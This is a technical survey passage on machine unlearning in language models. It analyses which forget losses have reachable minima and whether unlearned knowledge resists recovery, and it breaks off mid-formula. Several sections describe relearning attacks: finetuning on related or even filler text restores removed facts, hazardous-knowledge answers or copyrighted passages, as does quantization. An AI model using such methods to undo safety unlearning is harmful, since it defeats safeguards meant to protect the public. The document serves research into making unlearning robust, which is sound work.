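# Convergent unlearning losses and resistance to relearning

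## What unlearning, relearning and convergence mean

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen data's influence from a trained machine-learning model without training a new model from scratch. Privacy law can require a company to delete a person's data, copyright holders object when a model reproduces their books word for word, and some developers want language models that cannot help anyone build a weapon. Retraining without the data would remove its influence, but retraining a large language model for every request is too expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to edit the existing model, but a little further training, sometimes on harmless text, often brings the removed content back.

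One proposed remedy is to use an unlearning loss, the quantity that training reduces, that has a minimum. Some unlearning losses can decrease indefinitely, so training on them has no natural stopping point. The hope is that if training settles at a minimum, the model will stay there and the removed content will not return. This depends on several claims, each of which could fail separately, and stating them requires some definitions.

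### Unlearning by finetuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, denoted collectively by θ. In ordinary training, the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lowering it makes the training text more probable. Finetuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a smaller dataset.

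Unlearning by finetuning usually takes two datasets. The forget set, D_f, holds the data whose influence should go. The retain set, D_r, holds data on which behaviour should stay as it was. Each has its own loss, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

L(θ) = L_f(θ; D_f) + λ L_r(θ; D_r)

*Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents this as the typical formulation, in which methods differ in their choice of forget loss L_f. The retain loss L_r is commonly either the ordinary training loss on D_r or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on D_r. A larger λ better protects the retained behaviour but somewhat weakens forgetting.

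*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a standard test case, contains profiles of 200 fictional authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs. An experimenter finetunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to remove, say, ten of the authors while keeping the other 190. One question gives a birthplace and date of birth and asks for the author's full name, which is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The forget loss makes that answer less probable, while the retain loss keeps answers about the other authors probable. The crudest forget loss is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that gradient ascent can make weights and gradients grow without bound, which is one reason to look for losses with a lower bound.

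Unlearning is judged against the retrained reference, a model trained without the forget set. A perfectly unlearned model would behave just like it. When the facts to be forgotten are about invented authors, the reference is easy to make, because the experimenter only has to repeat the finetuning with ten authors left out. When the model learned the facts in its original training, making the reference means repeating that training, which almost nobody can afford.

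### The benchmarks

TOFU, the set of invented authors, is the most convenient benchmark and the most artificial, since the model learns about the authors in a short round of finetuning just before researchers try to remove that knowledge. They name its versions by the percentage of authors to forget, so forget05 means ten authors and forget10 means twenty.

WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) describes its biology part, WMDP-Bio, as 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biosecurity knowledge. Successful unlearning means low accuracy on these questions with little drop in accuracy on a general exam such as MMLU.

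MUSE covers copyrighted text, with one part built on the Harry Potter books and another on BBC news articles. It measures separately whether a model can reproduce passages verbatim and whether it can answer questions about them.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces LPF, earlier called Lesser-Known Facts (LKF), to test the removal of real facts that a model learned in its original training. It has 500 retain questions and 100 forget questions, which cover five fairly obscure historical topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. A typical forget question asks who was the first person executed at Salem (Bridget Bishop). A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase in a set of rewordings of the question. Another language model judges the answers.

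### Resting points, optima and basins

A model's parameters can be pictured as a position on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground there. A real model has billions of directions instead of two, but the picture still works well enough. Training moves the model downhill, using only the slope at its current position. The original model sits low in the landscape of its original training loss. Unlearning replaces that landscape with the landscape of L_f + λL_r, where the same position is on a slope, so training moves the model downhill again.

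The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. In the simplest form of training, each step moves the parameters a little way against the gradient, from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate.

A resting point is a position where the gradient of the full objective is zero, so that training no longer moves the parameters. For unlearning this means

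∇L_f(θ) = −λ ∇L_r(θ).

The model stops changing where the slopes of the two losses cancel. Neither slope has to be zero, so the forget loss alone may still push the model further. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory of relearning on such points.

The ground is also level on a hilltop and at the top of a mountain pass, so a resting point need not be a low point. A local optimum is a resting point at which every small move leaves the objective no lower. To tell the cases apart one needs the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the slope changes as one moves. Near a resting point, a small move δ changes the loss by approximately

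½ δᵀHδ.

Along a single direction, this reduces to half the curvature times the square of the distance. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 if the curvature is 1. If the curvature is positive in every direction, the point is a local optimum. If it is negative in any direction, a small move in that direction lowers the loss. A point is flat if small moves barely change the loss, and sharp if they change it a lot.

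A basin is a region of parameter space, wider than a single optimum, in which paths of low loss connect the models. A common test evaluates blends of two models, αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, as α runs from 0 to 1. Lang and colleagues apply it to pairs of unlearned models, and take the two models to share a basin if the forgetting and retention scores hold steady along this line. The test is a little crude, because a curved path of low loss may still connect two models when the loss rises along the straight line between them.

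A loss is convergent if it has a lower bound and training on it settles. Training can settle at the model's original optimum or at a new one. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) uses Hessians to analyze theoretically when unlearning updates can dislodge a model from its original optimum. In that paper, the updates "converge" if the parameters end up back at that optimum, which means unlearning has failed. The hope for convergent losses is that training leaves the original optimum and settles at a different one.

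### Relearning

Relearning happens when finetuning an unlearned model brings back the removed content. Someone may do this on purpose, with a copy of the weights or through a company's finetuning service. A business may also do it by accident when it finetunes the model on its own documents without knowing about the forget set.

The interpretation of a successful recovery depends on how closely the finetuning data resemble the forget set. The mildest test uses unrelated data, such as the 200 general-knowledge questions on subjects like geography and sport that Singh and colleagues use. The retain set is closer, since it resembles the forget set in style and often in subject but doesn't contain the answers. A still closer choice is to finetune on part of the forget set and test only on the rest. In all three cases, the finetuning data don't contain the tested answers, so if the answers reappear,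 the parameters probably held them all along. The most extreme test finetunes on the whole forget set. Recovery is then hard to interpret, because a model that had never seen the data would also learn them from this finetuning. Only the speed of recovery, compared with that of the retrained reference, is very informative in this case.

Benign relearning is relearning from data outside the forget set. The phrase comes from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* by Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), who use it slightly more broadly to include a limited part of the forget set, as long as that part does not reveal the test answers. Later work often refers back to their early experiments. In one experiment, they finetuned Meta's openly available Llama-2-7b on the text of the Harry Potter novels, along with questions and fan discussions, and then unlearned that material by finetuning on substitute answers. When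 asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After they finetuned it on excerpts that omitted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", it again answered "Hermione Granger".

The companion experiment on TOFU is harder to explain as a lucky guess than this one, where the name is famous and the excerpts mention her friends. Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of the invented authors from a small model, Phi-1.5, then finetuned it on questions that mentioned only one book by each author. One author's other book is *Le Petit Sultan*, a title that exists nowhere outside the dataset. The unlearned model gave "Tensor Law" instead, but after the finetuning it gave the right title again. Across both datasets, the missing keyword reappeared in more than 70% of attempts when the unlearning was shallow. Recovery became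 harder as unlearning went further.

Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds the same fragility. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied six methods to a model with 78.9% accuracy on the forget set. Accuracy fell to between 60.3% and 77.7%, depending on the method and learning rate, and finetuning brought it back to between 75.5% and 78.9%. This is weak evidence because they finetuned on the whole forget set and some of the methods had removed very little. Yin and colleagues ran a stricter test on TOFU. They finetuned on 20 forget examples, tested the model on forget examples left out of the finetuning, and found substantial recovery for all fourteen methods.

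Surprisingly, data that seem unrelated to the removed content can restore it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored forgotten answers on a Harry Potter benchmark about as well as passages on Harry Potter did. They attribute this to sentence form. In their TOFU experiments, questions asking for retained authors' full names restored the forgotten authors' names more readily than questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces and occupations did.

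An earlier benchmark study concluded that recovery depends on how closely the finetuning data match the forgotten topic, but it compared datasets of different sizes after one pass through each, so the larger ones got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best recovery along the way, on-topic data lost most of its advantage. Hu and colleagues had already seen recovery on TOFU decline after about 40 steps. Relearning resistance, meaning how little removed content returns, is therefore meaningful only for a stated dataset, learning rate and number of steps.

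Counting correct answers can miss how close a model still is to giving them. Yin and colleagues use the answer margin, the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor. If the correct token has probability 0.30 and a wrong one has 0.35, the model's top choice is wrong, but the margin is only about −0.15 and a small change would reverse the order. With probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9, the top choice is also wrong, but the margin is about −6.8 and reversing the order would take a much larger change.

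### The argument from convergence

With these terms the hope about convergent losses becomes an argument in four premises.

1. The unlearning loss has a minimum to converge to.
2. Training reaches that minimum, and it is a new optimum, distinct from the one the original model occupied.
3. A model at such an optimum is stable against small disturbances of its parameters.
4. Later finetuning is a disturbance of that kind.

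Therefore the removed content stays removed.

No published paper seems to state this whole argument outright. It combines claims that researchers have made mostly about bounded losses, which cannot fall below some fixed value. The first part comes from Singh and colleagues, whose forget loss measures how far the model's output is from a fixed reply such as "No idea" and always lies between zero and log 2 per token of that reply. They credit this bound, together with well-behaved gradients, with letting them continue unlearning much longer without instability, and they report that benign relearning also recovered less after long runs. They guess that this is because the model has moved further from the original, so relearning has to move it further back.

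Lang and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument when they write of "convergence to harder-to-disturb basins in the loss landscape". But they attribute this to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. They kept the unlearning losses the same, changed the optimizer, and found that cruder optimizers, especially ones that estimate gradients from loss values alone, often made the unlearned material harder to relearn.

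They also put the fourth premise into symbols. Starting from the unlearned parameters θ_u, relearning becomes a search for the change δ that minimises

ℓ_relearn(θ_u + δ; D_relearn),

where D_relearn is the finetuning data and ℓ_relearn the loss on them. Lang and colleagues treat δ as a perturbation of the weights, and they place it alongside quantization, the rounding of weights to fewer bits to save memory, which can also bring forgotten content back.

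## Which unlearning losses have a minimum to converge to

The first premise is that the unlearning loss has a minimum. Researchers often support it by pointing out that their loss is bounded, but "convergent" combines three conditions, and boundedness is only the first:

1. The loss has a lower bound.
2. Some finite setting of the parameters attains the minimum.
3. The training steps settle, so that the parameters stop moving.

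Three functions of a single parameter x show the difference between a loss having a lower bound, having a minimum, and converging to that minimum in training. The loss −x has no lower bound, and gradient descent increases x by the same amount at every step. The loss e^(−x) has a lower bound of 0 but never reaches it, so it has no minimum. Gradient descent on it takes smaller and smaller steps, but x still grows without limit, roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps. The loss (x − 3)² has a minimum at x = 3, but gradient descent converges to it only if the learning rate η is small enough. Each step multiplies the distance from 3 by |1 − 2η|, so a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the distance by a fifth, while a learning rate of 1.5 doubles it.

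Most of the bounded losses in the unlearning literature resemble e^(−x).

### A refusal with and without a finite minimum

A language model computes a score z_v, called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_v = e^(z_v) / Σ_u e^(z_u)

Suppose the forget loss trains the model to answer "No idea". The usual choice is the cross-entropy −ln q, where q is the probability of the next token of the refusal. This loss never goes below 0, and it equals 0 only at q = 1. Finite parameters produce finite logits, and the softmax of finite logits gives every token a positive probability, so q stays below 1. The log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), equal the refusal token's logit minus the log-sum-exp of the other tokens' logits. They are 4.6 at q = 0.99, 9.2 at q = 0.9999 and 13.8 at q = 0.999999, and they grow without bound as q approaches 1. The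 loss therefore meets the first condition, because it is bounded below, but fails the second, because no finite parameters bring it to 0.

A small change to the target repairs this. Instead of asking for certainty, the trainer asks for probability 1 − ε on the refusal token and leaves ε for the alternatives, a technique known as label smoothing. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) gives the formula for two classes, where t is the log-odds of the target class:

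ℓ(t) = (1 − ε) ln(1 + e^(−t)) + ε ln(1 + e^t)

As t grows, the first term falls and the second rises, eventually faster than the first falls. The slope of the loss is q − (1 − ε), so the minimum is at q = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, this is at log-odds of 4.6, where the loss is 0.056 instead of 0. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves that label smoothing gives finite optimal logits for any number of classes.

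Finite logits do not guarantee finite parameters, because the network must be able to produce those logits on every forget example at once. This is probably a mild requirement for a large model and a few hundred short answers. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a bounded loss discussed below, assumes that real logits can't become infinite anyway, because layer normalization and finite-precision arithmetic limit them in practice. That assumption is fair, but a minimum that exists only because of finite precision is very far from any usable model.

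### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent minimises the log-probability of the answer it is meant to remove:

L_GA = ln p_y

Here p_y is the probability of the correct token y. The loss is at most 0 and has no lower bound, since p_y can always move closer to zero. Because ln p_y = z_y − ln Σ_u e^(z_u), the derivative of the loss is 1 − p_y with respect to the correct token's logit and −p_v with respect to the logit of every other token v. A training step therefore lowers the correct token's logit by η(1 − p_y) and raises each of the others by ηp_v.

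When the model has memorised the answer and p_y = 0.9, the push on the answer's logit is 0.1. It rises to 0.5 at p_y = 0.5 and to 0.999 at p_y = 0.001, so it is weakest on answers the model knows well and close to full strength on answers it has already forgotten. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that training can keep reducing p_y by lowering the target's logit or raising other logits, and that neither has a limit.

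*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does the same calculation for a linear classifier, with logits θx for an input x, to show how fast the weights move. Once the model has stopped predicting the correct class, the gradient for that class's weights is approximately x. Each step therefore moves those weights by about ηx, where η is the learning rate, however many steps came before.

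Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, that some sequences need fewer updates than others, but gradient ascent keeps updating on all of them, and the extra updates damage the model's ability to write. In a run by Yin and colleagues, gradient ascent drove the loss on the retain set into the hundreds within about ten steps.

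Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

L_GD = ln p_y (averaged over D_f) + λ L_r

Adding the retain loss, which cannot go below 0, gives the sum a lower bound only if the retain loss rises fast enough as the forget term falls. If forget and retain examples used entirely separate logits, no value of λ would give the sum a lower bound. If the examples were identical, the sum would be (λ − 1) times the ordinary loss, which has a lower bound when λ ≥ 1 but then no longer causes forgetting. Real forget and retain datasets overlap partly, and whether their gradients balance at a useful point is a separate question about where training ends up.

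The sign of the forget term makes a visible difference at any weighting. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, trained models on TOFU with the forget loss either subtracted from the retain loss or added to it. Subtraction, which is gradient difference, took the model further from the original at every weighting they tried. They therefore avoid ascent altogether. They train a model θ_mem to memorise the forget set even better, and then step from the original model θ_0 in the opposite direction:

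θ_forget = (1 + α)θ_0 − αθ_mem

Forget quality on TOFU is the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained reference. Values above 0.05 conventionally count as success. For Llama-2-7B, forget quality rose from 0.015 at α = 0.5 to 0.063 at α = 4, then fell to 0.032 at α = 8.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the memorising stage converges. The proof assumes that every context in the data has more than one possible continuation, which excludes targets that assign probability 1 to a single continuation. TOFU records only one answer to each question, so the assumption probably does not hold there. The final model comes from arithmetic on two sets of weights, so training did not converge to it, and it is not guaranteed to be a minimum of a forget loss.

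### Bounding the weights instead of the loss

*Stable Forgetting* traces the divergence of gradient ascent from the loss back to the weights. Its theorem concerns a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers, under pure ascent. It starts from the lemma that if the cross-entropy on the forget data goes to infinity, so do the logits. The logits are the product of the last layer's weight matrix W and that layer's input a, and there are then two possibilities:

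- If a stays bounded, the product can grow without limit only if W does.
- If a does not stay bounded, the gradient with respect to W becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, because it is the push on the logits multiplied by a, and the push does not fade.

A further theorem extends the instability result to earlier layers. It assumes that the loss goes to infinity and does not include the retain loss. The evidence for instability under gradient difference, which does include a retain loss, is experimental.

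The proposed remedy leaves the ascent loss as it is and limits how far the weights can move. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction ABᵀ, where A and B are thin matrices. *Stable Forgetting* passes every entry of the correction through a bounded function φ:

W = W₀ + φ(ABᵀ), with φ(u) = tanh(u) or φ(u) = sin(ωu)

No entry of the correction can then exceed 1 in absolute value. The method needs an adapter because applying φ to the original weights would overwrite what the model originally learned.

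In a test where Phi-1.5 was trained to forget twenty TOFU authors, gradient norms under gradient difference with ordinary LoRA reached about 100,000 over 1,000 iterations. With the sine function, they stayed between about 10 and 100, and the weight updates levelled off after roughly 300 iterations. Forget quality was 0.94 with the sine function and practically zero (10⁻¹⁵) with ordinary LoRA. The scores for general usefulness were 0.52 and 0.28, respectively.

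With all other weights frozen, this gives the ascent loss a lower bound on a finite forget set. Whether finite parameters attain it depends on φ. The proof about bounded logits in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* suggests the difficulty with tanh. If tanh limits the logits, the best logits are finite, but the inputs to tanh have no finite optimum, because tanh approaches 1 without reaching it. An adapter with tanh has the same problem wherever the best value of an entry lies at its limit. Sine reaches 1 at a finite input, so it avoids this particular obstacle, and it also performed better in the experiments.

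*Stable Forgetting* leaves open whether an explicit penalty on large weights would work as well. In a linear classifier it should, since the ascent loss falls only in proportion to the weights while a squared penalty grows faster. In a deep network without normalization it may not, because the logits scale with the product of the weights of all the layers, and with three or more layers that product can grow faster than the squared penalty.

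### Slower divergence with NPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the direction of gradient ascent but weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Let r be the current probability of the whole answer divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) ln(1 + r^β)

and its gradient is the gradient of ln p(answer), the same as for gradient ascent, multiplied by the weight

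w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r = 1 and w = 1, so training begins exactly like gradient ascent. As r approaches zero, so does w. The parameter β controls how soon this happens, and as β goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

With β = 0.1, the weight fades slowly. If the answer has become a thousand times less probable, r^β is 0.50 and the weight is still 0.67. At r = 10⁻¹⁰, r^β is 0.1 and the weight is 0.18. But r is the ratio for the whole answer, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In a 20-token answer, r = 10⁻¹⁰ means each token has kept, on average, about 32% of its original probability. Long answers can therefore lose most of their forget gradient while the individual tokens are still fairly likely. Conversely, Yin and colleagues point out that a single deeply suppressed token can switch off the forget gradient for the entire answer.

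Yin and colleagues use NPO as an example of a token-saturating loss, one whose gradient with respect to the correct token's logit goes to zero as that token's probability does. A loss can saturate without having a minimum to converge to. The NPO loss has a lower bound of 0 but reaches it only at r = 0, which again requires infinite logits.

Saturation slows the model's drift but sets no limit on it. Zhang and colleagues proved the slowdown for logistic regression with two classes, at least as many parameters as forget examples, and nearly unrelated inputs. They measured distance by how much the model's log-odds on the forget examples had changed. After t steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the gradient ascent loss has moved the model a distance proportional to ηt, while NPO has moved it by a constant times ln(1 + cηt), where c depends on the data. NPO slows down because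 its weight is close to 2r^β when r is small. With β = 0.1, dividing r by another 22,000 makes the weight 2.7 times smaller, so the next such reduction takes about 2.7 times as many steps.

Zhang and colleagues thought some divergence "necessary and perhaps unavoidable", because unlearning is supposed to reverse an optimization. That reason seems weak, since the retrained reference has finite parameters and gives the forgotten answers low but unremarkable probabilities. In the measurements of Yin and colleagues on a one-billion-parameter model, the reference's average answer margin was −4.0, which corresponds to a correct token about 55 times less probable than its strongest competitor. Imitating such a model does not require driving anything to infinity. The divergence comes from using a loss that keeps decreasing as the probability of the forgotten answer falls.

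### Bounded losses with no finite minimum

The method of Singh and colleagues, JensUn, replaces the cross-entropy to a refusal with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far two distributions P and Q are from their average M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_v P_v ln(P_v/M_v) for the first term. When the target puts probability 1 on one refusal token, KL from the target to the model is −ln q, the cross-entropy discussed above. It grows without limit as q approaches 0, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2. Both reach their lower bound of 0 only at q = 1.

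The practical difference is in the gradients. Singh and colleagues prove that the sizes of the logit gradients, summed over all tokens, are

- KL: 2(1 − q)
- Jensen–Shannon: q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q)

| Probability q of the refusal token | KL gradient | Jensen–Shannon gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.046 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.275 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

At the start of unlearning a refusal is improbable, so the KL gradient is close to its maximum. At q = 0.01 it is 43 times as large as the Jensen–Shannon gradient. The retain loss does not oppose it at first, because that loss penalises departures from the original model and its gradient starts at zero. Singh and colleagues blame this unopposed gradient for an early loss of usefulness that further training did not repair. Jensen–Shannon's smaller initial gradient is an advantage, but it has little to do with having a minimum. Near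 q = 1 both gradients shrink in proportion to 1 − q, and both losses keep falling as q rises.

The Jensen–Shannon loss is also nearly flat near its maximum. At q = 0.000001, its gradient is about 0.00001. A small gradient is therefore poor evidence that a model has reached a minimum.

Cha and colleagues take a different approach with the inverted hinge loss, which replaces the unwanted token with the model's next-best choice instead of a refusal. If p_y is the probability of the unwanted token and p_* that of its strongest competitor, the loss is

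L_IHL = 1 + p_y − p_*

It lies between 0 and 2. Differentiating through the softmax gives

- p_y(1 + p_* − p_y) for the unwanted token,
- −p_*(1 + p_y − p_*) for the competitor,
- p_v(p_* − p_y) for any other token v.

The paper prints an extra −1 inside the last bracket. The version here must be right, because adding the same constant to all logits changes no probability, so the derivatives must sum to zero.

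When p_y = 0.001 and p_* = 0.6, the model has effectively forgotten the answer. The gradient on the unwanted token's logit then has magnitude 0.0016, compared with 0.999 under gradient ascent, as Cha and colleagues intended. But the gradient on the competitor's logit still has magnitude 0.24, so training keeps raising the competitor's probability at the expense of the other tokens. The loss would reach 0 only if the competitor had probability 1. Unlike an ordinary hinge loss, which becomes exactly flat once the right option is far enough ahead, the inverted version has no flat part at finite logits.

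### Losses with a reachable minimum

UNDIAL, from Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, sets a finite target. It takes the original model's logits, subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the token to be forgotten, and applies the softmax. The resulting distribution s is fixed, and the model trains on the cross-entropy

L_UNDIAL = −Σ_v s_v ln p_v

The gradient for each logit is p_v − s_v. It is zero when the model's distribution matches the target, which finite logits can achieve because every s_v is positive. If the unwanted token's probability falls below its target, the gradient changes sign and training raises the probability again.

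Subtracting γ from the logit lowers the token's log-odds by exactly γ, which determines the target probability at the minimum. If the original model gave the token probability 0.95, the target is 0.49 with γ = 3, so the loss has a minimum but the model has hardly forgotten when it gets there. The target is 0.0009 with γ = 10 and about 2 × 10⁻¹² with γ = 30.

Dong and colleagues found results consistent with this in GPT-Neo, a small open language model. They measured memorisation by how much of a training text they could extract, and writing quality by MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text. The original model scored 0.202 on extraction and 0.718 on MAUVE.

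| γ | Extraction (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 |

Raising γ from 10 to 30 changes little, as expected when the target probability is already negligible. By contrast, when Dong and colleagues raised NPO's strength setting from 1 to 2, MAUVE fell from 0.685 to 0.026. Forgetting with a finite target still lowers MAUVE, by more than a third even at γ = 10.

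Two proposals from 2026 also stop at a finite point without prescribing a full distribution. *BLADE* rewards uncertainty, measured by the entropy H of the next-token distribution, but only up to a threshold. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a setting κ between 0 and 1, its loss amounts to

max(0, κ ln V − H).

The loss lies between 0 and κ ln V, and its gradient is exactly zero once the entropy reaches the threshold. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and κ = 0.5, the threshold is the entropy of a uniform choice among about 180 tokens. Every model with entropy at or above the threshold minimizes the loss, so training on this term alone stops when the model reaches the threshold.

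*H2DF* (2026) works with the average negative log-probability s of the forgotten answer, and sets a lower target a and an upper target b for it. The derivative of the loss with respect to s is

−σ((a − s)/w) + γ σ((s − b)/w)

where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−u)), w sets how gradual the transition is, and γ here weights the upper target. When s is far below a, the first term is close to −1 and training acts like gradient ascent. When s is far above b, the second term reverses the direction. With γ = 1 the two cancel halfway, so targets of 2 and 4 give a resting value of 3. The upper target is optional, and without it the push fades but never reaches zero, which makes the loss another e^(−x). For news articles, the aim is to bring the loss on forgotten text near that of similar text the model never trained on. This is much closer to imitating the retrained reference than making the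 text as improbable as possible.

### Whether the steps settle

Even when a loss has a reachable minimum, the third condition must still hold, and it depends on the learning rate, the curvature and the noise from training on small random batches. At the minimum of the average loss, the gradients of individual batches need not be zero, so the parameters may keep moving around the minimum indefinitely. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* uses a quadratic approximation to give sufficient conditions for noisy, alternating ascent and descent steps to settle near the original optimum. The conditions are that the average step shrinks the distance to that optimum by some fixed fraction, and that the variation between batches is small compared with this shrinkage. A lower bound on the loss does not guarantee either condition. *H2DF* acknowledges that its own loss can still produce large steps, because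 it limits the gradient with respect to the score s but not how strongly s responds to the parameters.

The optimizer probably also affects most of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. If the entire gradient becomes ten times smaller and stays there, the steps soon return to nearly their old size. A saturating loss therefore need not produce shrinking steps under AdamW, unless another term, such as the retain loss, sets the gradient's scale. So the logarithmic rate that Zhang and colleagues proved for plain gradient descent may not describe their own language-model runs.

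Those runs nevertheless looked stable. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget 1% of the TOFU authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed. With NPO, it rose to a plateau after several epochs (passes through the data) and stayed there. But they also lowered the learning rate linearly after the first of ten epochs, which makes any loss appear to settle as the rate nears zero.

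Dong and colleagues obtained a less favourable result for NPO on MUSE. The distance to the target behaviour on the forget set hardly changed at first, then shrank briefly before the model collapsed, though later than with gradient ascent. In the same comparison, UNDIAL approached a stable distribution. Different data and settings could explain part of the disagreement about NPO, but a loss that slows the drift without ending it would produce both results.

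The JensUn loss can level off even though it has no finite minimum. In a run by Singh and colleagues on their set of obscure facts, forget accuracy reached 0% after 100 steps and the forget loss was almost constant by step 200. The retain loss rose to about 0.2 in the first 50 steps, then fell and levelled off around step 175. Training had settled for practical purposes, but the parameters may still have been moving, because the loss barely changes as q moves from 0.999 towards 1.

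The table lists each forget loss alone, except for gradient difference, which includes a retain loss by definition. "Can settle" applies when the learning rate is small enough and there is little batch noise.

| Loss | Bounded below | Minimum at finite logits | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | No | Do not settle; the push stays near full strength |
| Gradient difference | Only if the retain loss rises fast enough | Only where the two gradients balance | Can settle only at such a balance |
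| Gradient ascent with bounded adapters | Yes, with the other weights frozen | Logits stay finite, but tanh may need infinite adapter parameters | Levelled off after about 300 iterations with sine |
| NPO | Yes | No | Drift slows logarithmically under plain gradient descent |
| KL to a fixed refusal | Yes | No | Drift slows as the refusal becomes certain |
| KL to a softened refusal | Yes | Yes | Can settle |
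| Jensen–Shannon (JensUn) | Yes | No | Loss levelled off by about step 200; slow drift can continue |
| Inverted hinge | Yes | No | Drift slows as the substitute becomes certain |
| Flattened teacher (UNDIAL) | Yes | Yes | Can settle; stable on MUSE |
| Clamped entropy (*BLADE*) | Yes | Yes, a whole region | Can settle; gradient is exactly zero inside the region |
| Target band (*H2DF*) | Yes | Yes, if it has an upper target | Can settle with an upper target; otherwise drifts ever more slowly |

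## Whether training arrives at a new optimum

The second premise is that training reaches a new minimum. Training minimises L_f + λL_r, so the retain loss may stop the drift and let training converge even when the forget loss alone has no finite minimum. Training could still converge to the original optimum, or to a new one that is no closer to the retrained reference.

### Two kinds of resting point

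At a resting point ∇L_f = −λ∇L_r, so either both gradients are zero, or both are nonzero and cancel.

A model with a single parameter θ shows how the forget and retain gradients can cancel. Suppose the retain loss is ½(θ − 2)², the forget loss is ½θ², and λ is the weight on the retain loss. The combined gradient, θ + λ(θ − 2), is zero at θ = 2λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, this is θ = 1, where the forget gradient is 1 and the retain gradient is −1. With λ = 3, it is θ = 1.5. Neither loss is at its minimum at either point, so later training on the retain loss alone would start with a nonzero gradient.

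Adding a second parameter φ that affects only the output on the forget example changes the forget loss to ½(θ + φ)². Both losses are then zero at θ = 2 and φ = −2, whatever the value of λ. With extra parameters, the optimum can therefore be a point where both gradients vanish rather than a compromise between the two losses.

*Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) uses a general form of the rest condition called Pareto stationarity, in which some weighted average of the gradients is zero. With two losses, the weights are 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). The gradients are likely to cancel when the two datasets have a lot in common. *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (2024) gives the example of grammar, which a model may partly lose when it unlearns a text.

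Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, measure this conflict by the dot product of two gradients, g_f and g_r, of the ordinary training loss on the forget and retain data. Unlearning should raise the first loss without raising the second. They require each step to raise the forget loss by at least Q while moving the parameters no further than R, and they prove that the retain loss must rise, to first order, when

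g_r · g_f > ‖g_r‖ √(‖g_f‖² − Q²/R²).

If Q is half the largest increase possible within R, this means the angle between the gradients is less than 30 degrees. When gradient difference converges with nonzero gradients, g_f = λg_r and the angle is zero. Any further forgetting then reduces retained performance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's owner consider stopping once the threshold is crossed.

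### The original optimum already minimises the retain loss

In the two-parameter example, suppose the original model had memorised an output of 5 on the forget example, with θ = 2 and φ = 3. A model trained from zero on the retain data alone would end at θ = 2 and φ = 0, because training on those data doesn't change φ. The retain loss is zero for both models. It is also zero at φ = −2, where the forget loss above would take the model, well past the retrained model's value of 0.

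*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) studies this problem for models with enough parameters to fit all their training data in many ways. If the original parameters θ* fit every example, they also minimise the loss on the retain set, so a low retain loss isn't evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

Their theorem concerns updates of the form

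θ* − P_r g_r + P_f g_f + ξ,

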